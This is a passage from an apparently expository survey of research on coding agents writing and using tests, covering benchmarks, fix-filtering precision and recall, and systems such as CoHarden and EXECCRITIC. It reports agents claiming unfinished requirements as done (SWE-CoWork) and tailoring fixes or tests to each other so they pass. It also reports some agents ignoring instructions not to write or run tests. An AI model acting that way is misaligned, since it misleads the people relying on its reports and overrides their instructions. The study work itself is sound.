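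Choosing mutants that a single test catches also rewards breadth. A suite that tests 500 behaviours once each will outscore one that tests 100 behaviours very carefully. Many real bugs affect more than one behaviour. A mistake in how ast-grep reads its arguments might break a dozen commands at once, and almost any suite would catch it. Opus's suites scored 55.5%, but they might catch far more of these crude bugs, so the score doesn't show what share of ordinary bugs they would catch. Subtle bugs are the ones that tend to survive until the software is in use.

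The word "build" is also generous, because a program that passes 92.7% of 944 tests still fails about 69 of them. A developer would most like to know whether the agent's own tests would reveal those failures, but TestSuiteBench doesn't measure this because it runs the generated suites only on the original programs and their mutants.

In the *FeatureArc* (2026) benchmark, agents add features to a project in stages, testing their work as they go, and hidden tests then check each stage. The agent's last run of its own tests passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing self-test. A passing self-test is therefore very weak evidence that the feature works.

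Unfair hidden tests don't seem to explain much of this result, though Ding's audit showed that hidden tests can be unfair. The researchers traced the first unmet expectation in each of 60 failed stages. A specification stated 34 of these expectations outright, 12 followed from the specifications, and the remaining 14 followed from the code the agent started with.

Agents also often report that they have finished when they haven't. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in a simulated company where they had to collect requirements from colleagues before writing the code. Of the requirements that agents reported as completed, 31% failed their tests. The eleven models tested included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem isn't confined to older models.

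Formal specification, where the agent states mathematically what a correct program must do, offers a parallel. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) looked at 187 programming problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them (81.8%), so it could solve these problems without being able to say exactly what counts as a solution. Some of the difference may come from the language, since models have seen far more Python than formal specifications.

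These results suggest that agents can verify much of what they build, but their tests miss enough of a written specification that passing them is weak evidence that the program meets it. The specification often plainly states the requirements they miss.

### Looking for defects without a bug report

A specification can also describe existing software that contains undiscovered bugs. The agent can then read the code but, unlike in SWT-Bench, isn't given an issue describing what is wrong. *SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026) has 100 such tasks built from 78 Python projects, each with several recorded defects. The agent receives the functional requirements and has to decide what to test and where to look.

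Across seven agents, 91.47% of the tests passed on the current code, and they covered 80.48% of the code that the relevant changes touch, but the fail-to-pass rate was only 26.36%. The tests mostly worked and ran the right code, yet mostly behaved the same whether or not the defect was present. Some of this is expected, since a good test of a neighbouring behaviour passes on both versions. Still, neither the pass rate nor the coverage is a good measure of how many defects the tests expose. This is consistent with the weak link between coverage and bug finding within a single model.

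In a separate task, the agents ran tests and used the results to locate defects. They found 78.11% of the affected files but only 51.29% of the affected functions. Writing their own tests instead of relying on the project's existing ones improved these figures by 4.99 and 2.77 percentage points, respectively. For locating defects, at least, that is a modest gain for the effort of writing a test suite.

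In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Google engineers Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that writes the missing specification itself. They used 90 bugs from Google's production code. For each bug, they gave an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash the corrected source file, removed the existing tests and told it nothing about the bug. One version of the agent wrote tests straight away. The other first wrote down what must be true before each function runs and what the function guarantees afterwards, then turned those conditions into tests. The researchers then ran the tests on the buggy version of the code.

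More than 94% of the suites passed on the corrected code, but a single run caught only 37% of the bugs with the direct method and 41% with the written conditions. With five runs, at least one suite caught the bug in 53.4% of cases with the direct method and 63.2% with the written conditions. Like the AdverTest results, these figures measure how often the tests would catch the bug if it returned, because the agent saw only correct code.

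For 61.1% of the bugs in one run, the conditions the agent wrote down included the rule that the bug broke. Its tests caught 54.9% of these bugs, compared with 19.4% of the bugs for which the rule was missing. Bugs that break an obvious rule may be easier to catch anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how much writing the rule down helped. Even with the right rule in its notes, the agent failed to write a test that exposed the bug in almost half of the cases.

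## Using generated tests to select and guide fixes

A repair agent can't see the reference tests, but it can use generated tests to check whether its fix works. A program can run them on finished fixes and discard those that fail, or an agent can run them while it works and revise its fix until they pass. Either way, the tests have to accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones. A success rate measures only a small part of this, because it is based on how the tests behave on the old code and on a single correct fix.

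### Filtering finished fixes

In 2024, Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both fixes and tests for the same issues, then kept a fix only if it passed every generated test. Of the fixes kept, 47.8% were correct (the filter's precision), more than double the share without the filter, but the filter kept only 20% of the correct fixes (its recall).

Suppose an agent has written 100 fixes, one for each of 100 issues, and 20 of them are correct. A filter with roughly that precision and recall would sort them like this:

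| | Correct fixes | Wrong fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Discarded | 16 | 76 | 92 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A developer who reads the 8 kept fixes finds 4 correct ones. Without the filter, finding 4 would take about 20 readings.

Validation efficiency is the number of correct verdicts that the tests yield for the tokens, time and money spent on them. Here the filter gives 80 correct verdicts, by keeping 4 correct fixes and discarding 76 wrong ones. Discarding every fix would also give 80 correct verdicts, without any tests. When most fixes are wrong, the number of correct verdicts is therefore a poor guide unless correct fixes kept and wrong fixes discarded are counted separately. In this example, the filter leaves about 12 fewer fixes to read, but it requires 100 test-writing runs (about $100 at SWE-agent's 2024 costs) and loses 16 correct fixes. That may suit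 a team with a large backlog that wants a few trustworthy fixes, but it is a poor choice for someone who needs one particular bug fixed.

Recall was low mainly because so many of the tests were wrong, and a wrong test usually rejects even a correct fix. SWE-agent fixed 50 issues in these experiments and wrote successful tests for 44, but only 7 issues were in both groups. The precision figure is also based on very few fixes. A recall of 20% means that only 10 or 11 of the roughly 50 correct fixes were kept, and 11 correct fixes out of 23 kept would give the precision of 47.8%. The 95% interval for 11 out of 23 runs from about 29% to 67%.

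Better tests improve recall. Ahmed and colleagues ran five tests from Otter++ on the fixes of 22 leading systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and discarded a fix only if all five failed. Precision ranged from 65% to 92%, and recall from 30% to 41%. With tests from e-Otter++, recall rose to between 47.9% and 72.8%, and the filter still improved precision substantially. These precision figures aren't comparable with the 47.8% from 2024, because leading systems produce a larger share of correct fixes before filtering.

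A fix that passes generated tests may still be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of the evidence, cites results on 449 tasks in which agents' first fixes had passed generated tests. In one set, 50 of 229 such fixes (22%) failed the hidden evaluation, and in another, 58 of 176 (33%) did.

### What a fail-to-pass test lets through

On the faulty ticket machine, the fail-to-pass test `fare(6) == 3` passes with the correct fix, `age < 6`, but it also passes with `age < 5`, a wrong fix that makes five-year-olds pay.

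Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, give a real example from the mathematics library SymPy. In issue sympy-21612, SymPy printed fractions without the brackets they needed when the denominator was itself a fraction such as 1/X. The brackets matter because 6/(1/2) is 12, while 6/1/2 is 3. The reference fix widens a check in the printing code so that it recognises these denominators. A plausible wrong fix leaves that check alone and simplifies the expression before printing, so the awkward fraction disappears from the user's example but the fault remains. Three tests that all fail on the old code react differently to the two fixes:

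| Test | What it checks | Reference fix | Wrong fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | The exact output for two expressions | passes | fails |
| Lax | That the output differs from the known wrong text | passes | passes |
| Misaligned | That the output is the simplified form, `c*(a**3+b)` | fails | passes |

SWT-Bench gives the rigorous test and the lax test the same credit. To tell such tests apart in general, Tan and colleagues needed a supply of plausible wrong fixes. For each generated test, they had GPT-5-mini write 280 variants of the reference fix. It wrote 56 without special guidance and 56 with each of these instructions:

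- Hide the symptom, for example by catching the error that the test looks for.
- Apply only part of the reference fix.
- Add a shortcut for the exact input in the test and leave the faulty code in place.
- Replace the key expression with a similar one, as in changing `age < 6` to `age < 5`.

They then ran every variant against both the generated test and the reference tests, which sorts the variants into four groups:

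| | Passes the reference tests | Fails the reference tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the generated test | Both accept it | The generated test is too lax |
| Fails the generated test | The generated test is too strict | Both reject it |

The laxity rate is the share of all variants in the top right cell:

laxity rate = variants that pass the generated test but fail the reference tests ÷ all variants

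If 70 of the 280 variants landed there, the laxity rate would be 25%. In the bus example, `age < 5` would land there if the developers' tests check a five-year-old's fare. Tan and colleagues call a fail-to-pass test lax if its laxity rate is at least 20.2%, and rigorous if it is lower.

The prompt showed GPT-5-mini both tests and asked for variants that pass one and fail the other, so the pool targets each test's weak points. A laxity rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of an agent's real mistakes would get past the test. The classification also doesn't use the bottom left cell, so a test can count as rigorous even if it rejects many valid alternatives to the developers' fix.

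### Giving the tests to a repair agent

Tan and colleagues next measured whether the distinction affects repair. They gave a repair agent, OpenHands with GPT-5-mini, published tests from LogicStar, e-Otter++, AssertFlip and OpenHands, one at a time. They compared each result with the same agent's result on the same issue without a test.

| Tests given to the agent | Number of tests | Resolve rate without the test | Resolve rate with it | Change (points) |
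|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

On average, fail-to-pass tests raised the resolve rate by about four points, and all of that gain came from the rigorous half. The "misaligned" row contains every test that wasn't fail-to-pass, so it may include tests that never failed as well as tests that reject the reference fix.

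The cutoff of 20.2% is the median laxity rate, so half of the fail-to-pass tests are lax by construction, and the experiment can't show how common lax tests are in absolute terms. The pattern also holds at cutoffs of 5% and 50%. At 5%, the rigorous tests added 8.6 points and the lax ones added 2.5. At 50%, they added 5.6 and 0.0 points, respectively. These results imply that tests with laxity rates between 5% and 20% helped about as much as those below 5%, while tests between 20% and 50% added almost nothing.

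A bigger concern is that the reference tests are used both to determine whether a generated test is lax and to grade the agent's fix. A "rigorous" test is one that accepts and rejects much the same fixes as the reference tests, so seeing it should help an agent pass them. When the reference tests check for something the issue never mentions, as OpenAI found in some SWE-bench Verified problems, a fair generated test can look lax. The gain of 8.5 points comes partly from better repair and partly from extra information about how the benchmark grades fixes.

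The gain also varies by test writer. Rigorous tests beat lax ones for all four, but LogicStar's rigorous tests raised the resolve rate by 13.8 points, compared with 4.9 to 6.4 for the others. They account for about 27 of the 47 extra fixes. Each issue can appear up to four times in the data, always compared with the same single run without a test, so if that run fails by chance, the issue can count as several gains.

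Misaligned tests from AssertFlip (−12.6 points) and LogicStar (−9.4) did the most damage. OpenHands' own misaligned tests made almost no difference (+0.7), possibly because a test from the same agent and model tends to contain a mistake that the repair agent would have made anyway.

### Scoring tests on many fixes

Variants written by a model to defeat a test may not resemble the mistakes that agents make. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 82,579 fixes that coding agents wrote for 619 issues in ten languages. Of these fixes, 27,749 pass the official tests and 54,830 fail them. Most of the issues come from SWE-bench Pro, a repair benchmark with longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified. Lu, Wang and colleagues ran each generated test suite on all the fixes for its issue.

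| Model | Reproduces the issue | Wrong fixes rejected | Correct fixes accepted | No errors at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is the share of issues for which the suite reproduces the bug, accepts every correct fix and rejects every wrong one. This standard is very hard to meet with an average of about 133 fixes per issue, and it would be harder with more. The differences between the top three models in that column are not statistically significant. Lu and colleagues removed issues that a panel of test writers could consistently reproduce, so all the scores are lower than they would be on ordinary issues.

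The middle columns are more useful to someone who wants a filter. Of the 100 imagined fixes above, a filter with rates like those of Claude Opus 5 would keep about 13 of the 20 correct ones and at most 11 of the 80 wrong ones. Its precision would be a little over 50%, about the same as in the 2024 example, but its recall would be 67% instead of 20%.

A test suite can reject most wrong fixes without distinguishing them from correct ones. The mistaken test `fare(6) == 2`, for example, rejects almost every wrong fix, but also every correct one. Kimi K3's suites reproduced only a third of the issues but still rejected 80.2% of the wrong fixes, presumably in part because many of the suites failed on everything. In these results, the tests' main weakness as filters is that they reject so many correct fixes, which the laxity rate doesn't measure.

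A fail-to-pass test can accept wrong fixes and reject correct ones, as an issue in the web server Caddy shows. The server failed to start if its `default_bind` setting, which lists the addresses to listen on, contained more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the old code and passed with the reference fix. However, it accepted a fix that the official tests reject, because it did not check the order of the addresses as they do. It also required an error when the list is empty, and so rejected a fix that the official tests accept. Across all the fixes for this issue, the test rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones. The issue specifies neither the order of the addresses nor what should happen when the list is empty, so some of the test's errors are only disagreements with the official tests.

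*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses planted faults, called mutants, instead of agents' failed attempts. The benchmark has 2,636 mutants for 800 issues and scores the tests written for an issue by how many of its mutants they detect. An agent writes the mutants, which are meant to be more realistic than those from conventional mutation methods. Models' tests detected 71.04% of conventional mutants on average, but only 39.81% of the agent's, so a detection rate means little unless we know how subtle the faults were. Unlike Lu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues have no pool of alternative correct fixes, so they can't measure how often a test rejects a valid fix that differs from the developers'.

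### One agent writing both the fix and the test

Developers usually submit a fix and its test together. In co-generation, one agent does the same, writing both in a single run. The agent has to understand the bug only once, but a misunderstanding can make both the fix and the test wrong.

In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) compared five sets of instructions on 120 bugs at Google, in six programming languages. They told an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro to write only a fix, only a test, the test and then the fix, the fix and then the test, or both in any order. The agent had 20 attempts at each bug under each set of instructions, with at most 25 steps per attempt.

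With 20 attempts per bug, all three kinds of co-generation produced a correct fix for about as many bugs as the fix-only agent, and a fail-to-pass test for about as many as the test-only agent. The order of writing the fix and the test made little difference to these totals. The agent that could choose its own order fixed eight bugs that the fix-only agent missed, and missed four that the fix-only agent fixed, but in nearly all of these cases only one attempt in 20 had succeeded, so luck could explain the difference. This agent edited a test first in only a quarter of the attempts in which it edited anything.

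Cheng and colleagues then examined how well an agent's test predicts whether the fix in the same attempt is correct. These figures are for the agent that chose its own order:

| Attempts kept by the filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 18% | 100% |
| Those with a test | 24% | 58% |
| Those whose test fails on the old code and passes on the agent's fix | 44% | 41% |
| The same, if a model also agrees that the failure matches the bug | 45% | 41% |
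| Those whose test is fail-to-pass by the reference fix | 77% | 36% |

Before filtering, 18% of the fixes were correct, almost the same share as SWE-agent's in the 2024 experiment. The agent's own check raised precision about as much as it did there, with twice the recall. The last row requires the reference fix, so nobody could use it in practice, but the gap between 45% and 77% shows how much a more reliable test would raise precision. When the agent wrote the test first, 48% of the attempts that passed its own check had a correct fix, slightly more than the 43% when it wrote the fix first.

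Including a test can make a fix less likely to be selected. Google's system normally groups identical patches from the 20 attempts and picks one from the largest group. Tests vary more than fixes do, so patches with tests split into smaller groups. Cheng and colleagues changed the selector to group patches by the fix alone and then prefer one that includes a test. The share of selected patches with both a correct fix and a fail-to-pass test rose from 8% to 16%, while precision for fixes stayed at about 30%.

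When the researchers inspected failed attempts, the most common problem was that the final patch contained no test. In most of these cases, the agent had written a test and then deleted it, usually because it treated the test as a temporary aid. In other attempts, the agent tailored the fix to its own incomplete test or wrote a test to match its own wrong fix, then stopped investigating because the test passed.

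### Do wrong tests and wrong fixes go together?

Tan and colleagues measured this overlap with OpenHands and GPT-5-mini on 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Compared with doing one job at a time, co-generation raised the share of issues with a fail-to-pass test by 11.8 points, to 72.3%, but it raised the resolve rate by only 3.0 points, to 61.7%. The results for each issue divide as follows:

| | Fail-to-pass test | Wrong test | Total |
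|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 233 | 34 | 267 |
| Wrong fix | 80 | 86 | 166 |
| Total | 313 | 120 | 433 |

If errors in the test and the fix were independent, both would be wrong for 166/433 × 120/433 = 10.6% of the issues, or about 46. The actual number is 86, 1.87 times as many. Tan and colleagues suggest that the agent bases the test and the fix on the same misreading of the intended behaviour.

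Part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that some issues are harder than others, and a hard issue makes a wrong test and a wrong fix both more likely, even if separate agents write them. The experiment with injected tests allows a rough check, because the same agent and model wrote tests and fixes in separate runs. The fix was wrong for 60% of the issues with a wrong test and for about 28% of those with a fail-to-pass test. Joint errors were therefore about 1.5 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. More than half of the excess thus seems to occur even when tests and fixes are written in separate runs, though the two sets of issues differ slightly. Writing both in one run probably makes the problem worse, but separating them wouldn't remove it.

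In the 80 issues with a fail-to-pass test and a wrong fix, the agent stopped because its test passed on its own fix. The same test also passes on the reference fix, so SWT-Bench would count it as a success even though it passed on the agent's wrong fix.

### CoHarden: strengthening the test and the fix together

Tan and colleagues built CoHarden to address both problems. It makes the agent write a test before it has a fix to copy from, then uses wrong variants of the fix to expose weaknesses in the test:

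1. The agent writes a reproduction test from the issue. It may not edit the source code yet.
2. It looks for the cause of the bug, writes a fix and strengthens the test, which must fail on the old code and pass with the fix.
3. A model writes up to 12 wrong variants of the agent's fix, using the four instructions described above.
4. A program runs the variants against the new test and the previous one. If more than 20% of them pass the new test but fail the previous one, the test has become laxer. The program restores the original test, keeps the fix and starts another round.
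5. Otherwise the loop ends, provided that the agent has changed the test. If it hasn't, it gets another round, up to five in total.

Before each further round, the agent sees variants that passed its test. In the ticket machine example, it might have the correct fix, `age < 6`, and the test `fare(6) == 3`. After seeing that `age < 5` also passes, it could add `fare(5) == 0`. The feedback also includes an instruction to check whether the agent's own fix misses the same case, so a weak test can lead it to a missing part of the fix.

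The loop doesn't need the reference fix or the reference tests, but the check in step 4 is weaker without them. Comparing a test with its predecessor only shows whether the test has got worse, so the laxity rate is zero if both versions accept the same wrong variants.

With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden resolved 69.4% of the 433 issues and wrote fail-to-pass tests for 78.9%. Tan and colleagues also tried it without each of its main parts:

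| Version | Resolve rate | Fail-to-pass tests |
|---|---|---|
| CoHarden | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Without writing the test first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Without hardening | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Without either (ordinary co-generation) | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary co-generation with five rounds of general self-review | 63.8% | 66.7% |

The version without hardening wrote the most fail-to-pass tests but resolved the fewest issues, so choosing between these systems by their test-writing scores would have meant picking the worst one for repair. Neither part of CoHarden added much without the other, and extra rounds of general self-review recovered less than a third of the gain.

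It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the wrong variants. The prompts for the later rounds also contain much repair advice that the self-review version did not receive, such as looking for the same fault in similar functions and checking whether the real cause lies deeper in the code. Testing a version with the same advice but no variants would separate the two effects.

CoHarden costs $0.84 per issue with GPT-5-mini, compared with $0.56 for ordinary co-generation, and the variants account for less than a tenth of CoHarden's cost. It also improved the resolve rate with larger models, by 6.2 points over ordinary co-generation with GPT-5.4 and by 7.9 points with Claude Opus 4.5, but it cost $18.07 per issue with Claude Opus 4.5.

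### Tests from a separate agent

Alternatively, a repair system can use tests written by a separate system. Zhang and colleagues gave tests from ReProAgent, their four-stage test writer, to three repair systems running on Qwen3-Coder. SWE-agent received the tests in its prompt. Agentless used them as an additional filter on its candidate fixes. A simple pipeline built for the experiment ran them on each fix and retried up to five times if they failed.

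| Repair system | Lite, without | Lite, with | Verified, without | Verified, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 143 | 153 | 317 | 327 |
| Agentless | 93 | 100 | 188 | 201 |
| Simple pipeline | 99 | 120 | 194 | 226 |

The figures count resolved issues, out of 300 in SWE-bench Lite and 500 in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent resolved only ten more issues on each benchmark with tests, so another run could give a noticeably different result, but the count rose in all six comparisons. SWE-agent already writes its own scripts to reproduce bugs, which may be why it gained less than the simple pipeline. The pipeline's gain also includes the benefit of several attempts, because the version without tests had no feedback to prompt a retry.

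*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and prevents the repair agent from changing the test. A test agent works from the issue and the old code and has five chances to submit a test that fails cleanly on that code. The program then freezes the test. A repair agent writes a fix, sees the test's output and can revise the fix up to five times. If the test passes, the program submits the fix at once. The repair agent may also submit a fix that fails the test if it judges the test to be wrong.

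In one Django issue, the first fix checked the type of the `real_apps` argument only if it wasn't empty. The frozen test used an empty list and failed because the code didn't raise an error. The repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the test passed. If the repair agent had written the test itself, it might well have overlooked the empty list again.

This arrangement makes it possible to change the source of the tests and keep everything else the same. Both agents used Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, and Tao and colleagues also trained each of them for its role. The last two columns give resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three repair runs:

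| Source of the tests | Fail-to-pass tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Reference tests | | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained model made repair worse, because they were usually wrong and led the repair agent to change fixes that already worked. For these agents, tests start to help at a fail-to-pass rate somewhere between 22% and 62%. Above that point, the benefit of a higher rate shrinks quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fail-to-pass tests for 25.6 percentage points more of the issues than the trained Qwen model did, but the repair agent resolved only about one point more with them. This may be partly because Tao and colleagues trained the Qwen model on more than the fail-to-pass criterion.

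Its training began with 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised the fail-to-pass rate from 22.2% to 39.6%. Doubling the number of examples brought no further improvement. Reinforcement learning then took the rate to 62.2%. In that stage, a test that wasn't fail-to-pass earned no reward. A fail-to-pass test earned 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on how well it separated up to eight fixes that the researchers already knew to be correct or wrong. The measure was balanced accuracy:

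balanced accuracy = (share of correct fixes accepted + share of wrong fixes rejected) ÷ 2

A test earned 0.5 if it scored at least 0.8, and 1.0 if it classified every fix correctly. Both lax and overly strict tests lose marks under this rule. Lu and colleagues found a related result when they fine-tuned another Qwen model on examples of test writing. When they chose and scaled up the examples by how well the tests distinguished correct fixes from wrong ones, the share of issues for which the model's tests made no errors roughly tripled, and the model's own repairs also improved.

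The fully trained pair resolved 72.6% of the issues, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent without tests. Training the repair agent accounts for 7.1 of those points, and the tests add the other 4.3. The full system also does more computation, and Tao and colleagues didn't compare it with a repair agent given the same amount of computation. The test writer's fail-to-pass rate varied widely across other languages, from 66.7% in Rust and 58.3% in C++ to 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java.

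Stronger models can also benefit, but the gain depends on the benchmark. With GPT-5.6 in both roles, generated tests raised the resolve rate from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro, where feedback from the reference tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests cover too little of what a Pro issue requires. The median Pro issue has three fail-to-pass reference tests, compared with one in Verified, while the test agent concentrates on a single behaviour. A test that checks only one of three required behaviours is lax in Tan and colleagues' sense, because it accepts any fix that gets that one right.

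## How coding agents test their own work, and what it costs

Most repair agents have no separate test writer and decide for themselves whether to write a test, how often to run it and when to stop. A rigorous test from outside can improve a repair, but a test the agent writes may contain the same misunderstanding as its fix.

Chen, Peng and colleagues studied this behaviour in 5,000 recorded runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, 2026). They took 3,000 runs from a public leaderboard, one per issue for each of six models, and generated the other 2,000 with altered prompts. Every run used mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases and leaves the rest to the model.

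### What the recorded runs contain

A program searched each run for new Python files with names like `test_fare.py` and counted the commands that ran them. The last two columns cover only runs that created such a file.

| Model | Runs with a new test file | Resolve rate | Test executions, resolved issues | Test executions, unresolved issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 4.82 | 6.07 |
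| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 2.67 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 5.37 | 6.49 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 7.14 | 9.67 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 3.64 | 4.64 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but came within three points of the top model. Every model that wrote enough test files to compare ran its tests more often on issues it failed to resolve than on those it resolved. On average, these models wrote their first test file about 40% of the way through a run and their last at about 80%.

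Many of these files are barely tests in the usual sense. They contain 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and only 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one. On the faulty ticket machine, `print(fare(6))` displays 0, and the model has to act as the oracle by reading the output and identifying 0 as wrong. The script ends without an error whether it prints 0 or 3, so it would be useless as a regression test.

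None of this shows how testing affects the resolve rate. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 differ in far more than their testing habits, and GPT-5.2 may just be better at fixing bugs. Within a single model, failed fixes can lead to more testing. When the first fix for a hard issue doesn't work, the agent runs its tests again and may still fail to resolve the issue.

For five of the six models, resolved runs contained a test file more often than unresolved runs did. Pooling the runs from all six reverses this, with test files in 71.6% of resolved runs and 73.2% of unresolved ones, because the weaker models write more test files and account for more of the failures.

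### Asking for more tests, or fewer

To get better evidence of causation, Chen and colleagues reran four of the models on the same 500 issues with changed prompts. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had room to write more tests, to create at least one runnable test file. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to create any new test files or scripts, and removed the standard advice about edge cases from their prompts.

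| Model | Instruction | Runs with a new test file | Issues resolved | 95% interval for the change (points) | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% → 95.6% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% → 97.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 97.6% → 30.2% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
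| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 88.4% → 14.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

The changes in token use are statistically significant for every model except Gemini, but none of the changes in resolved issues is. Calls to the model rose by 5.5% for GPT-5.2 and fell by 35.4% for Kimi. Kimi's input tokens fell by a larger percentage than its calls, partly because each call resends the earlier conversation, and a shorter run has less of it to resend.

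Chen and colleagues measure compliance as the share of issues on which a model switched in the requested direction. This share was 93.2% for GPT-5.2, 36.8% for Gemini, 68.0% for Kimi and 74.6% for DeepSeek. Gemini's figure is low only because it already wrote test files for most issues. It switched on 184 of the 190 issues where it hadn't. Allowing for this, Kimi complied least, still writing test files for about three issues in ten despite being asked not to.

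### What the prompts left in place

Under Chen and colleagues' instructions, a model that stopped creating test files could still run the project's existing tests or pass a few lines of Python to the interpreter without saving them. Their experiment therefore measures the value that new test files add beyond those alternatives.

GPT-5.2 evidently used the projects' own tests. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted every launch of a test framework in 7,745 public runs, including launches on those tests. It found 2.0 launches per issue for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent, although the sample for that model has only 115 runs.

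The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that new test files have no effect. Kimi's interval includes a loss of 6.4 points, or 32 issues, which most developers would care about. Both models that received the discouraging prompt resolved fewer issues. Together they gained 91 issues and lost 113, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven.

Each model attempted each issue only once per prompt, so the individual changes are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 resolved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously resolved. A second run with the original prompt might well have changed as many results, but nobody did one. The leaderboard runs for the other three models also used slightly older versions of the scaffold, and Chen and colleagues accessed some of the models through different services. These differences could hide a small effect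 or create the appearance of one.

### Repair without running the code

Lin and colleagues left agents fewer ways to check their work by running code. They gave three agents 200 issues, 100 each from SWE-bench Lite and Verified, and compared normal runs with restricted ones. In the restricted runs, they told the agent not to execute tests or project scripts and didn't install the project's dependencies. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Codex used GPT-5.2.

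| Agent | Benchmark | Resolved without execution | Resolved with execution | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% | 54% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 73% | 13% | 8% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% | none |

Execution added 1.25 points on average. Pooling the four rows gives a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +4 points, so a large benefit on these issues is unlikely but a modest one is quite possible. Claude Code sometimes ignored the ban and tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue. When the researchers blocked the commands outright, it resolved 63% of the Verified issues, four points fewer than in normal runs.

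Memorisation could explain part of this, since a model that has memorised the reference fix gains little from testing it. To address this, Lin and colleagues ran a third agent, OpenCode, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training ended before SWE-bench Verified came out. It resolved 10% of the issues with or without the ban. But the issues are older than the benchmark, so they could still have been in the model's training data, and a 10% resolve rate leaves little room for the ban to lower it.

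Execution may also add so little because the agents were running tests that could not detect what was wrong with their fixes. Claude Code ran tests after its first edit in 80 of its failed repairs, and in 65 of those at least one test run had passed. For Codex, the same was true of all 52 such repairs.

Feedback from better tests does help. When Tao and colleagues let GPT-5.6 run the reference tests, its resolve rate on Verified rose by 8.2 points, about twice the gain from generated tests. Running code seems to help much more when the test checks the right behaviour, and agents often write tests that don't.

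### Measuring efficiency from recorded runs

A recorded run contains every command, its output and the number of tokens, so researchers can calculate several measures of efficiency from it without running anything again:

- **Test executions per issue.** This shows how much an agent tests, but the definition matters. Lin and colleagues count 10.5 per issue for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, about twice Chen and colleagues' figure, because they include the project's own tests.
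- **Share of executions ending in an error.** Chen and colleagues' averages run from about 8% for Gemini to 31% for DeepSeek on unresolved issues. An error can come from a reproduction test failing as it should, from a missing module or from another command on the same line. A low share proves little when most scripts only print.
- **Calls and tokens per resolved issue.** This is the total for all runs, including the failures, divided by the number of issues resolved.

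The last measure follows directly from Chen and colleagues' figures:

| Model | Input tokens per resolved issue, original prompt | Input tokens per resolved issue, altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 338,000 | 369,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 898,000 | 876,000 |
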